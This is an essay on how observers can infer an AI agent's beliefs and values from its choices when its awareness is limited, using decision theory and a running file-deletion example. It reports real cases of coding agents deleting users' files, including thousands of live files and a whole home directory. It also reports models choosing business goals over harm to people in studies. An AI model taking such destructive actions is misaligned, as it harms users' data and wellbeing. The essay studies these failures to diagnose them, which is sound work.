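# Inferring an AI System's Beliefs and Values from Choices Made under Limited Awareness

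## What a choice depends on

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what an agent prefers from what it chooses when other options were available. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 for the study of consumers. Researchers now reason the same way about AI systems. If a system deletes a user's files when it could have kept them, it seems to care too little about the files. That conclusion assumes that the system saw its situation as the observer sees it, which may be false. A bad choice can come from an error of value, in which the system weighs outcomes wrongly, or from an error of perception, in which it misses an option or a consequence, misjudges a probability, or fails to draw a conclusion from what it knows.

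The problem arises in practice with AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files, and found that 39% involved deletion. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover the data, some or all of it was permanently lost in 40% of cases.

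### The parts of a decision

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent finds a large folder. Deleting the folder is worth 10. Archiving it to another drive before deleting it is worth 8, because archiving takes time. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Given the agent's evidence, the probability is q = 0.05 that the folder is the user's only copy of its contents, and destroying an only copy is a loss of L = 100. The agent deletes the folder.

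The menu is the set of options open to the agent, here all three. The consideration set is the part of the menu that the agent compares before choosing, which may be only some of it. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) takes the term from marketing research, where it is used for shoppers who look at only some of the brands on sale.

The agent has some idea of what could follow from each option in its consideration set, but there may be events it doesn't conceive of at all. Decision theorists call this unawareness and distinguish it from thinking an event improbable. An agent that thinks something is unlikely to be the only copy can still look for a second one, but an agent that has never considered the possibility won't think to look. The agent assigns probabilities to the events it does conceive of, and these depend on which conclusions it draws from the facts it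 has. Much of decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, although no real agent does.

The remaining inputs are the utilities, numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. Here, "wants" and "believes" mean only that utilities and probabilities, put into a rule of choice, would predict what the agent does. We can use these numbers without settling whether a language model has feelings about the outcomes.

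### Three rules

The standard rule of choice is to take the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here a is an option, s is a way the world might be, p(s) is the probability that the agent gives to s, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking a if s holds. Deleting the folder has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (10 − 100) = 5, or 10 − qL. Archiving has a utility of 8 whether or not a second copy exists, so it is the best choice. Deleting is better only when qL is below 2, which requires a probability q under 0.02 if the loss L stays at 100, or a loss under 40 if the probability stays at 0.05.

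Agents do not always take the best option, even by their own lights. A language model usually samples its output, so one prompt can lead to a deletion in one run and an archive in the next. The softmax (or logit) rule allows for this:

P(a) = exp(α · EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(α · EU(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options the agent compares. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this rule to infer what people want from the routes they take. The parameter α sets how noisy the choices are. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always picking the best option. With α = 1, an agent whose beliefs about the folder are all correct archives it in about 95% of runs and deletes it in about 5%, so a single deletion could be a slip. An agent that deletes the folder in most runs needs some other explanation,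 because archiving has the higher value (8, against 5 for deleting) and the rule therefore makes it the more probable choice at every α above zero.

Evans and colleagues warn against attributing too much to noise. People depart from the best choice in systematic ways, and an observer who treats a steady bias as random error may conclude that people do not want what they repeatedly fail to choose. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. They also calculate expected utility using the agent's own beliefs, even mistaken ones, so a false belief can explain a choice that would otherwise look like a strange preference.

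Classical revealed preference works backwards, from choices to a ranking, and needs no probabilities. If an agent chooses x when y is also available, it reveals a preference for x over y. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that these revelations never contradict each other. Writing c(S) for the option that the agent picks from menu S, and taking x and y to be different options:

If c(S) = x and y is in S, then c(T) ≠ y for every menu T that contains x.

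Suppose an agent deletes a folder when it could have archived it. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, the agent must not archive the folder when choosing from another menu that also includes deletion, as long as the facts are unchanged. If the agent's choices from every possible menu obey the axiom, a single ranking of the options accounts for all of them. By this reasoning, the deletion shows that the agent prefers deleting to archiving.

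Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the reasoning holds only for an agent that considered archiving. They describe a person who picks the best item on the first page of search results when a later page has an item she would have liked more. Her choice is not evidence of how she would rank the two.

### Five explanations of one deletion

An agent that never considered archiving compares deleting (5) with leaving the folder alone (0), and deletes. It judges both the risk and the loss correctly, but deleting is the best option it has thought of.

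If it never occurred to an agent that a copy might be the only one, it leaves the possible loss out of its calculation and compares 10 with 8. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a similar real case. A developer told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The agent's test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the model never thought that a folder might point elsewhere, or thought of it but judged it not worth checking.

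Misjudging the probability alone can also lead an agent to choose deletion. An agent that puts q at 0.01 sees the danger and dislikes it as much as it should, but it values deletion at 10 − 1 = 9 and the alternative at 8.

The agent may also have had the facts but not connected them. For example, one file in the project might exclude the folder from the nightly backup, and another might mention that the user has thrown out the laptop that held the originals. Together, these facts imply a one-in-twenty chance that the folder holds the only copy. An agent that has read both files but not connected them still plans as though a second copy certainly exists, and again compares 10 with 8. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar case, in which the code contained everything needed to foresee the loss. Claude Opus 4.8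 was testing that a script's deletion command would never hit the user's home directory. The test correctly flagged the directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step then deleted it because the code used the same variable name for both steps.

Finally, the agent may have considered every option, foreseen the loss and estimated its probability correctly, but given the loss a weight of 20 when it should be 100. Deletion then has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9, compared with 8 for archiving.

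The table gives the values each agent calculates and the share of runs in which the softmax rule with α = 1 leads to deletion.

| The agent | Delete | Archive | Leave | Runs ending in deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes no error | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5% |
| never considered archiving | 5 | not compared | 0 | 99% |
| never conceived of an only copy | 10 | 8 | 0 | 88% |
| puts q at 0.01 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 73% |
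| did not connect the facts | 10 | 8 | 0 | 88% |
| weighs the loss at 20 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 73% |

Of the five errors, only the low weight on the loss is an error of value. The rest are errors of perception. The low weight and the low probability give identical rows because 0.05 × 20 and 0.01 × 100 both equal 1, so no number of choices of this kind would let an observer tell the two errors apart.

### Why the difference matters

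The five agents choose differently once the situation changes. If they learn that there is a one in twenty chance that the folder is the only copy, the agent that had put q at 0.01 starts to archive, and the agent that weighs the loss at 20 continues to delete. If they learn that the folder is certainly the only copy, the agent that never thinks of archiving leaves it alone (0 against −90) and the disk stays full, while the other four archive. Suppose instead that the archive drive is full and q is known to be 0.2. An agent with the right values leaves the folder, because deleting comes to −10. For the agent that weighs the loss at 20, deleting comes to 6, so it deletes. Its error affects how it values deletion in every situation that puts the same files at risk, including those where it has full information.

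Harm that a system causes knowingly also calls for different remedies from harm it causes unknowingly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, groups risks by the remedies that fit them. It defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake as a system causing harm without realising it. For mistakes, it suggests more capable models, keeping systems out of extreme-stakes settings, automatic checks on the safety of actions, and staged deployment. For misalignment, it proposes better oversight during training, followed by monitoring and access controls like those a company would apply to an insider it does not trust.

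Their distinction is close to the one between errors of perception and errors of value, but not identical, because they use "knowingly" very broadly. They count a model as misaligned even if training has taught it to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. *The Shadow Self* (2026) draws a different line, using the name "capability-driven value misalignment" for bad behaviour that comes from limits such as hallucination. Much of that behaviour would count here as error of perception.

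A fix aimed at the wrong cause can fail or have side effects. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, has a section on safety training to avoid data-destructive actions. If, purely for illustration, such training acted like a fixed penalty of 3 on every deletion without an archive, the agent that put q at 0.01 would value deletion at 6 and archive instead. But it would also archive a folder of temporary files that it knows to be worthless, because deletion would be worth 7 and archiving 8, and it would waste 2 each time. The agent that never considered archiving would still delete the user's folder, because 2 is more than 0.

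Two recent studies seem to disagree about which kind of error is more common in practice. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent failures offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. For example, one coding agent's tests ran against a live production database, which the control replaced with a temporary one. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and in those the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%.

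This is good evidence that much of the harm began with something the agents did not see, but weaker evidence that their values were sound. A warning that the tests *will* drop the production database makes the loss close to certain, and at q = 1 even an agent that gives the loss a weight of only 20 would archive, because archiving scores 8 and the alternative scores −10. The result is therefore evidence that the agents cared at least somewhat about the loss, but much weaker evidence that they cared enough.

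*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite diagnosis and attributed models' harmful choices to their priorities, because the models' judgments of harm were broadly in line with human ones. It gave language models managerial scenarios with two options, one that met a business goal by harming people and one that spared them but did worse on the goal. The models separately rated which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 meant that the goal-serving option was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. Qwen-3-8B gave the severest average rating, 1.07, but chose the harmless option in only 7% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest, 2.99, and chose the harmless option in 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the most reluctant to damage cheap, replaceable objects. When only such objects were at stake, it met the business goal in just 13% of scenarios, much like the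 agent that archives worthless files.

A rating given on request shows that a model can recognise a harm, but not that it takes the harm into account while choosing. Still, the two studies are compatible. Simhi and colleagues stated both options and the harm in the prompt, so the model was unlikely to miss an option or fail to foresee the consequence. Wang and colleagues left the agent to find the hazard. An agent can both overlook hazards and give too little weight to harms it has been told about, and each design is suited to catching one of these faults.

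Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split the rate of harmful actions into two factors: how often a model reaches the point of either doing the harm or refusing, and how often it then does the harm. In their simulated agent tasks, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had low harm rates mostly because it never reached that point, and refusals explained much less. Ten deletions in a hundred runs might come from an agent that found the folder every time and deleted it in ten runs, or from one that found it in only ten runs and deleted it each time.

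Developers face the same ambiguity when they explain a failure in public. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model had tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home directory by "an honest mistake" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). That describes an error of perception. But according to OpenAI's own system card, cited in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model can take destructive actions instead of asking the user, and instructions to be especially persistent make this worse. An instruction to persist gives the model no information about which files matter, so its effect looks more like a change in what the model weighs, unless the instruction removes asking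 from the consideration set. The deletions are consistent with all three explanations.

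## Why choices alone do not fix beliefs and values

Expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, so we can infer only their product from an agent's choices. The agent that puts q at 0.01 and the agent that weighs the loss at 20 delete the folder equally often because the first agent's low probability has the same effect as the second agent's low weight.

### Trading probability against utility

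The same trade is possible for any agent. Suppose an agent has probabilities p(s) and utilities u(a, s). An observer can replace the probabilities with almost any others, p′(s), as long as no state that the agent thinks possible gets a probability of zero. The utilities that go with them are:

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × p(s) / p′(s)

In every state, p′(s) × u′(a, s) equals p(s) × u(a, s), so every option keeps its expected utility. The softmax rule depends only on expected utilities, so the agent makes mistakes just as often.

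An observer might insist that the agent that makes no error and puts q at 0.05 actually puts it at 0.01. To keep the expected utilities at 5 for deleting and 8 for archiving, the observer has to multiply the agent's utilities by 5 in the state where the folder is the only copy, and by about 0.96 in the other state. Deleting the only copy then has a utility of −450 instead of −90. Archiving has a utility of 40 if the folder is the only copy and about 7.7 if it isn't.

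Under the new numbers, archiving is worth five times as much in one state as in the other, even though it leaves the user with free space and a safe copy in both. Economists call such utility state-dependent. Leonard Savage excluded it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. With that assumption and his other axioms, an agent's choices fit only one set of probabilities.

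The assumption lets an observer measure q with a bet. The observer offers the agent a bonus unrelated to the folder and lets it choose between receiving the bonus if the folder turns out to be the only copy and receiving it with a known chance of 3%. The agent that puts q at 0.01 takes the known chance, and the agent that puts q at 0.05 bets on the folder. Once the observer knows q, it can infer the weight the agent puts on the loss from the agent's rate of deletion.

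The bet mismeasures the agent's probability if the bonus is worth more in one state than in the other. A spare backup drive, for example, is worth more to someone whose folder is the only copy. If it is worth five times as much, the agent that puts q at 0.01 will treat the bet on the folder as equal to a known chance of about 4.8%, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the agent's probabilities were fine.

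It is also hard to tell from choices whether the assumption holds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. In a simpler version, tomorrow's exchange rate will be either 100 or 150 yen to the dollar, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and receiving a dollar in the second. Her choices are consistent with two readings. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks them equally likely. If a yen is worth the same to her in both, she gives the first case a probability of 0.6, because a dollar buys 100 yen in that case and 150 in the other.

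*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) allowed utility to vary with the state and added a different kind of evidence, which is what the agent would prefer if the states had certain stated probabilities. Telling the two folder agents that q is one in twenty similarly distinguishes them, but the observer must assume that each agent believes the number and that hearing it does not change the agent's utilities.

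### Planners and rewards

So far the agent's only possible fault has been a wrong probability. An observer who allows for every kind of fault learns much less. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation. The paper was motivated by machines that learn what humans want, but its formal results apply to any agent.

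They assume the observer knows the agent's entire policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation it could meet, which is more than anyone knows in practice. They then split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's biases and limitations. In the folder example, errors of perception would belong to the planner and the error of value to the reward.

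For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always output the same policy. So without an assumption about the planner, seeing an agent delete folders doesn't rule out any reward function.

The mirror image of a sensible explanation is harder to exclude than a planner that ignores its reward, which one might hope to rule out as strange. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as if it were its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). If p applied to R gives π, then −p applied to −R also gives π, because the two minus signs cancel. The agent that weighs the loss at 20 could therefore be valuing the three options at 9, 8 and 0 and picking the best, or valuing them at −9, −8 and 0 and picking the worst. On the second account, it deletes files because that is the option it values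 least.

Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, but the difference between them matters when someone modifies the agent. Shah and colleagues suggest more capable models as one remedy for mistakes, and these help if better planning serves a good reward. If the anti-rational account were true, however, repairing the planner without changing the reward would reverse everything the agent does. The difference also matters when a machine tries to help the agent by maximising the reward it has inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever such a machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half the worst possible regret.

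In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs and goals as an observer's way of describing a system. They ask which combinations of a goal and a believed environment would make the system's behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial, and usually there are many. They count having many descriptions as a strength of the approach because, on their view, the observer chooses how to describe the system and there need not be a single right answer. This position is coherent for someone who wants to predict a system as it stands, but a developer deciding whether to retrain a model's priorities or give it better information needs a reason to prefer one description.

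### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the usual scientific practice of favouring the simplest theory that fits the data, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, which is a standard way to make Occam's razor precise.

If a planner and a reward together fit the policy, running the planner on the reward produces the policy with very little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few short instructions can also turn the policy into a useless pair that fits it. One such pair is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent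 does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The true pair's anti-rational twin is only two minus signs longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish the twin from the true pair either.

The claim that the true pair is more complex than the useless ones rests on an argument, not a proof. A realistic account of a person has to state how large each bias is in each situation. For instance, an irrelevant number that people have just seen changes what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't settle which part of a choice is bias, because people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's judgment can change between occasions. A true account must therefore add to the policy which parts of choices are biases and how large each bias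 is in each situation.

The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest program, and Armstrong and Mindermann can only reply that no reasonable language is like that. They also considered a measure that counts running time, which gave much the same result, and a rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex. This rule excludes the useless pairs above but allows others that use one trick to behave uselessly in some situations and a different trick in the rest.

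The discussion of biases is about people, and an AI agent might have a simpler set of biases. The argument about the anti-rational twin doesn't depend on how complex the agent is, so it applies fully to a language model.

People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that no amount of observation could supply them. One example, which nobody would think to state, is that the agent picks what it likes best and not what it likes least.

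Looking inside the agent may give further evidence of what it believes and wants. In one example, Alice is playing poker and calls with a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has judged from his confident play that he has the two cards. The second explanation reverses both her belief and her desire, so it leads to the same choice. If Alice were a short program, reading the code could show which explanation was right. One program would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call when they were above one half, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call when they were below one half. But the reader would have to trust that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one,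 and the parts of a brain or a neural network don't come with labels.

### When the observer's model is nearly right

Practical methods avoid these results by assuming a planner, such as the softmax rule. This leaves open how much the behaviour reveals if the assumption is true, and how wrong the conclusions could be if it is slightly false.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer the first question exactly for the three planners in common use. The first always takes an optimal action, the second follows the softmax rule, and the third maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Under the last two, all the rewards that produce the same policy rank every possible policy in the same way, so an observer can use any of them equally well as long as the environment does not change. Under the first, the rewards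 that fit the observed policy have the same optimal policies but can rank the others differently.

The guarantee disappears when the environment changes, as the folder example shows. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 10 for deleting the folder when a second copy survives and −90 when none does. At q = 0.05, its average reward for deleting is 5. Another agent gets a reward of 5 for every deletion, whether or not a copy survives. The two agents behave identically on this machine. On a machine where q is 0.2 and the archive drive is full, deletion averages −10 for the first agent, so it leaves the folder alone, but still averages 5 for the second, so it deletes the folder. Skalse and Abate show that for all three planners, any change in what actions lead to, however small, removes the guarantee. They compare reward functions on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (as different as possible), and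 the rewards that fit the behaviour in the old environment always include some at a distance of 1 in the new one.

The softmax method tolerates a wrong value of α, because a noisier agent still chooses better options more often. The method that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error. None of the three methods tolerates even a tiny mistake about what the agent's actions lead to, or about how heavily it discounts later rewards. Such a mistake can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

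These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate say that their proof of a related result, on small errors in the observed policy, shows a problem only for agents that hardly care about anything. But a mistake about the agent's beliefs also distorts the inferred values in ordinary cases. An agent that deletes the folder in 73% of runs at α = 1 must have qL = 1. An observer who takes q to be 0.05 concludes that the agent weighs the loss at 20. If the agent really puts q at 0.01, it weighs the loss at 100, and the observer has mistaken its misperception of the risk for weaker concern about the loss.

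Steinhardt and Evans's post on the AI Alignment Forum gives everyday examples of inferences that go wrong in this way. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours concludes that she wanted a walk. Someone keeps forgetting a password, and the observer concludes that he likes resetting it. The observer can also be wrong about what the agent was able to do. If the observer thinks an unavailable action was available, the agent will seem to place a high value on avoiding that action.

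Another test of the inference used a case of procrastination. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer wants to know how much she values finishing. After six days, a method that assumed optimal choices plus noise assigned a very high probability to her valuing finishing at less than 1. When she finished, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A second method allowed that she might give extra weight to present effort, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

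Checking predictions may not expose such a mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days, and a theory that has her goal right but gets a few details wrong may score lower. Similarly, a theory can correctly predict 99 of an agent's 100 runs and be wrong about the one in which the agent meets a serious hazard.

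Data about what would have happened in other circumstances may not be enough either. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a smoker named Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many imagined situations, but most people would still doubt it because of what they know about addiction. That knowledge is a normative assumption in the sense above. Steinhardt and Evans mention that one partial solution is to give more weight to choices people make after long reflection, but add that nobody has yet turned this into a practical and safe algorithm.

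### What behaviour can still bound

An observer who cannot identify the right explanation of an AI system's choices may still be able to say what all the explanations that fit those choices have in common. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer this way about a system that moves into a new environment. They assume that the system chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect. They also assume grounding, which means that the model is right about the effects of the system's actions in the environment where it was observed, and that the observer can see the utility the system is pursuing.

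The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which takes one of two values. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose if a separate drug held every patient's blood pressure at the value 40% of them have naturally. For those 40%, the records show how each treatment works. The other 60% might respond in any way once the drug changes their blood pressure, and the system may believe anything about how they would respond.

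| Share of all patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| good outcome at this blood pressure | 20% | 40% |
| bad outcome at this blood pressure | 20% | 0% |
| never seen at this blood pressure | 60% | 60% |
| good outcomes the system might expect with the drug | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

The system may therefore estimate that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4 (40% against 80%) or better by as much as 0.8 (100% against 20%). Without any data the range would run from −1 to 1, so observing the behaviour narrows it, but not enough to rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match the records perfectly but lead to different choices once the patients take the drug.

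The bounds get tighter when the new situation was already common in the old environment, and in some cases an observer can prove that the system will not take a certain action. There are no bounds if the system knows only that something has changed, not how. Behaviour reveals almost nothing about some beliefs. For example, an observer can never tell from behaviour whether a system believes its decision would have served a person equally well if that person had belonged to another group. The observer can, however, use behaviour to set bounds on how much harm the system believes its decisions cause, compared with a default action.

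These assumptions make it hard to explain a bad choice. Grounding means that the system made no errors of perception in the observed environment, and a visible utility leaves no room for a hidden error of value. Bellot and colleagues relax both assumptions. If the probabilities in the system's model may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (a standard distance between distributions), treatment 1 could be worse by about 0.55 instead of 0.4. If the system privately pursues some other measure of health, and that measure is good at least 90% of the time when the visible one is, the figure is 0.64. If nobody knows how the private measure relates to the visible one, the range returns to −1 to 1, and an observer can predict nothing about the new environment from the system's behaviour.

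### Narrowing the set of explanations

The pessimistic results all show that some assumption is necessary, but the assumptions that help are often modest. Watching the medical system in several environments tightens the bounds on what it will do in a new one. Knowing that no hidden factor links blood pressure to the outcome, once the observer takes some recorded variable into account, also tightens them. Skalse and Abate cite similar findings for reward functions. Combining data from several environments leaves fewer reward functions that fit, and a more realistic model of human choice leads to smaller errors. More environments cannot rule out the anti-rational twin, because it fits in all of them, but few observers will mind excluding it by assumption.

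An observer can learn more from an intervention than from a long record of choices. Suppose the user tells the agent that there is a one in twenty chance that the folder is the only copy, and the agent still deletes it more often than it archives it. Whatever α is, the agent must then value deletion more than archiving, so qL is below 2. Even if the agent did not accept the user's number exactly, any q between 0.025 and 0.1 means that L is below 80, so the agent gives the loss less than its proper weight of 100. The observer can therefore identify an error in the agent's values without knowing exactly what q or L is.

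That conclusion holds only if the agent compared deleting with archiving. If archiving never occurred to it, the deletion shows only that it prefers deleting to leaving the folder alone, which requires qL to be below 10. An agent that weighs the loss at the full 100 meets that condition whenever q is below 0.1, so its values may be exactly right.

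## Inferring which options were considered

Choices alone cannot show whether an agent thought of archiving. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the general point in 2008. As Masatlioglu and colleagues report it, any choices are consistent with any preferences if there are no restrictions on consideration sets, because an observer can always claim that the agent considered only the option it chose. For example, an agent that archives every folder might much prefer to delete them but never think of deleting them.

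Any inference therefore needs an assumption about which options the agent considers. Many economists make an assumption only about how this consideration set changes with the menu, not about how the agent forms it. They then compare the agent's choices from different menus.

### Taking options away

Write Γ(S) for the options that an agent considers when its menu is S. The agent takes the option in Γ(S) that it likes best. Masatlioglu and colleagues call Γ an attention filter if it meets one condition:

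If x is in S but not in Γ(S), then Γ(S \ x) = Γ(S).

Here S \ x is the menu S without x. Under this condition, removing an option the agent overlooked does not change what it considers. Someone who reads only the first page of search results meets the condition, because taking an item off the second page doesn't change the first. An agent that doesn't know it is missing anything also meets it, since it cannot notice the removal. So does an agent that weighs which options are worth inspecting, because if it ignored both c and d when it could have inspected either, losing d gives it no new reason to inspect c.

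The exception is a menu that gives the agent information. If an observer rules out archiving by filling the archive drive, the agent may take the full drive as a sign that other copies exist and lower its estimate of q.

Suppose an agent takes x from a menu, but takes something else once the observer removes y. If the agent had overlooked y, the condition implies that removing y would not have changed its consideration set, so its choice would have stayed the same. The agent must therefore have considered y, and since it took x anyway, it prefers x to y. So whenever the agent takes y from a menu that includes x, it has overlooked x.

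Suppose an agent deletes the folder when it can delete, archive or leave it, but leaves the folder alone when archiving is unavailable. By the rule, it considered archiving and prefers deleting to archiving, so the observer can rule out that archiving never occurred to it. The agent may still have this preference because it got a probability wrong or didn't foresee a loss, since it ranks options by their expected utility as it sees them.

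Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017), in *When more is less*, start from a different idea, that too many options can leave a person worse off. They assume that an agent that considers an option in a large menu also considers it in any smaller menu that contains it, a condition often called a competition filter. For example, a shopper who notices a product on a crowded shelf will also notice it on an emptier one. Under this condition, the agent in the folder example must have considered deletion in the smaller menu, because it chose deletion from the full menu. It left the folder alone when choosing from the smaller menu, so it prefers leaving the folder alone to deleting it. The deletion was therefore a mistake, which the agent made because it overlooked leaving the folder alone when it had three options.

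The same two choices therefore imply, under one assumption, that the agent prefers deleting to archiving and, under the other, that it missed an option it prefers to deleting. Both conclusions can be true of one agent. For example, an agent that ranks leaving first, deleting second and archiving last, and overlooks leaving in the full menu, satisfies both conditions.

The remaining menus may not settle the ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues analyse a cycle which, in terms of the folder, adds two choices to those above. The agent deletes when it can only delete or archive, and archives when it can only archive or leave. Two accounts fit an attention filter:

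| Ranking, best first | What the agent overlooks |
|---|---|
| leave, delete, archive | leaving, whenever archiving is available |
| delete, archive, leave | deleting, when the only alternative is leaving |

Both accounts rank deleting above archiving, so an observer can be sure of that ranking. The competition filter rules out the second account, because an agent that considers deletion among three options must also consider it among two.

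In other cases the two conditions lead to opposite rankings. An agent might archive when all three options are open, but take the other option whenever archiving is one of only two. Under the attention filter, it prefers archiving to both alternatives, since removing either one changes its choice. Under the competition filter, it likes archiving least, since it considers archiving in both pairs and rejects it each time. The first reading fits an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, in which an agent finds it hard to choose between the two obvious options, so it searches further and discovers a better one. The second fits an agent that overlooks good options in a long list. Before applying either condition to an AI system, an observer needs some idea of whether the system searches further when a choice is hard or overlooks good options when there are many.

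An attention filter can also overturn a preference that looks obvious. In another of their examples, a supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each, and a customer visits only the first. The store puts y and z there whenever it has them. It never puts x beside y, because both come in large boxes, and it puts t there only if there is space left over. The customer never buys x while y is in stock, yet her other choices show that she prefers x to y. With all four products in stock, she buys z. When y sells out she buys x, which shows that she prefers z to y. When z sells out as well she buys t, which shows that she prefers x to z.

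### Agents that choose consistently

Under both conditions, an observer learns about preferences only from choices that break the weak axiom. If an agent's choices obey it, the agent may be comparing every option or considering only the one it chooses.

The agent from the first section that never thinks of archiving is an example of this gap. Apart from random slips, it deletes the folder whenever it can and otherwise leaves the folder alone. An agent that compares all three options and likes archiving least would make the same choices. The observer cannot tell the two agents apart, even though the first would value archiving at 8, above both alternatives, if it thought of archiving.

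Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, measured how much this matters in practice, using data from an earlier experiment with ten options, which form 45 pairs to rank. Assuming only an attention filter, they could not recover any preferences for 63% of the subjects. Adding the assumption that everyone considers at least two options before choosing let them rank at least 5 pairs for every subject and 9 on average, which is about a third of what they could have ranked by assuming full attention.

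The extra assumption works partly by combining uncertain facts. Suppose someone chooses x from {x, y, w} and y from {y, w}. She compared both options in the smaller menu, so she prefers y to w. In the larger menu she compared x with at least one of the others, so she prefers x to y or x to w. If she prefers x to y, she also prefers x to w, because she prefers y to w, so she prefers x to w in either case.

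More than 99% of the subjects whose choices fitted the attention filter also fitted the stronger version. Freer and Nosratabadi take this to suggest that the assumption is not very restrictive, but a good fit does not make it true. If the only options are archiving the folder and leaving it alone, the agent that never thinks of archiving will leave it alone. An observer who assumes that the agent compared both options will wrongly conclude that it prefers leaving the folder alone, and nothing in its choices will contradict this. The assumption is more plausible for someone looking at a short list of goods than for an agent that has to think of its own options.

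Small menus are also a poor test of the attention filter. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, cite results showing that the filter can explain any pattern of choices among three options and 324 of 864 patterns (37.5%) among four. An experiment with only the three folder options therefore could not show that an agent's attention works differently.

### Consideration that varies between runs

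So far the agent has considered the same options every time it faced the same menu. A language model may think of archiving in one run and not in the next. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that an agent considers each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and takes the best option it considers. It therefore takes a when it considers a and nothing that it likes better:

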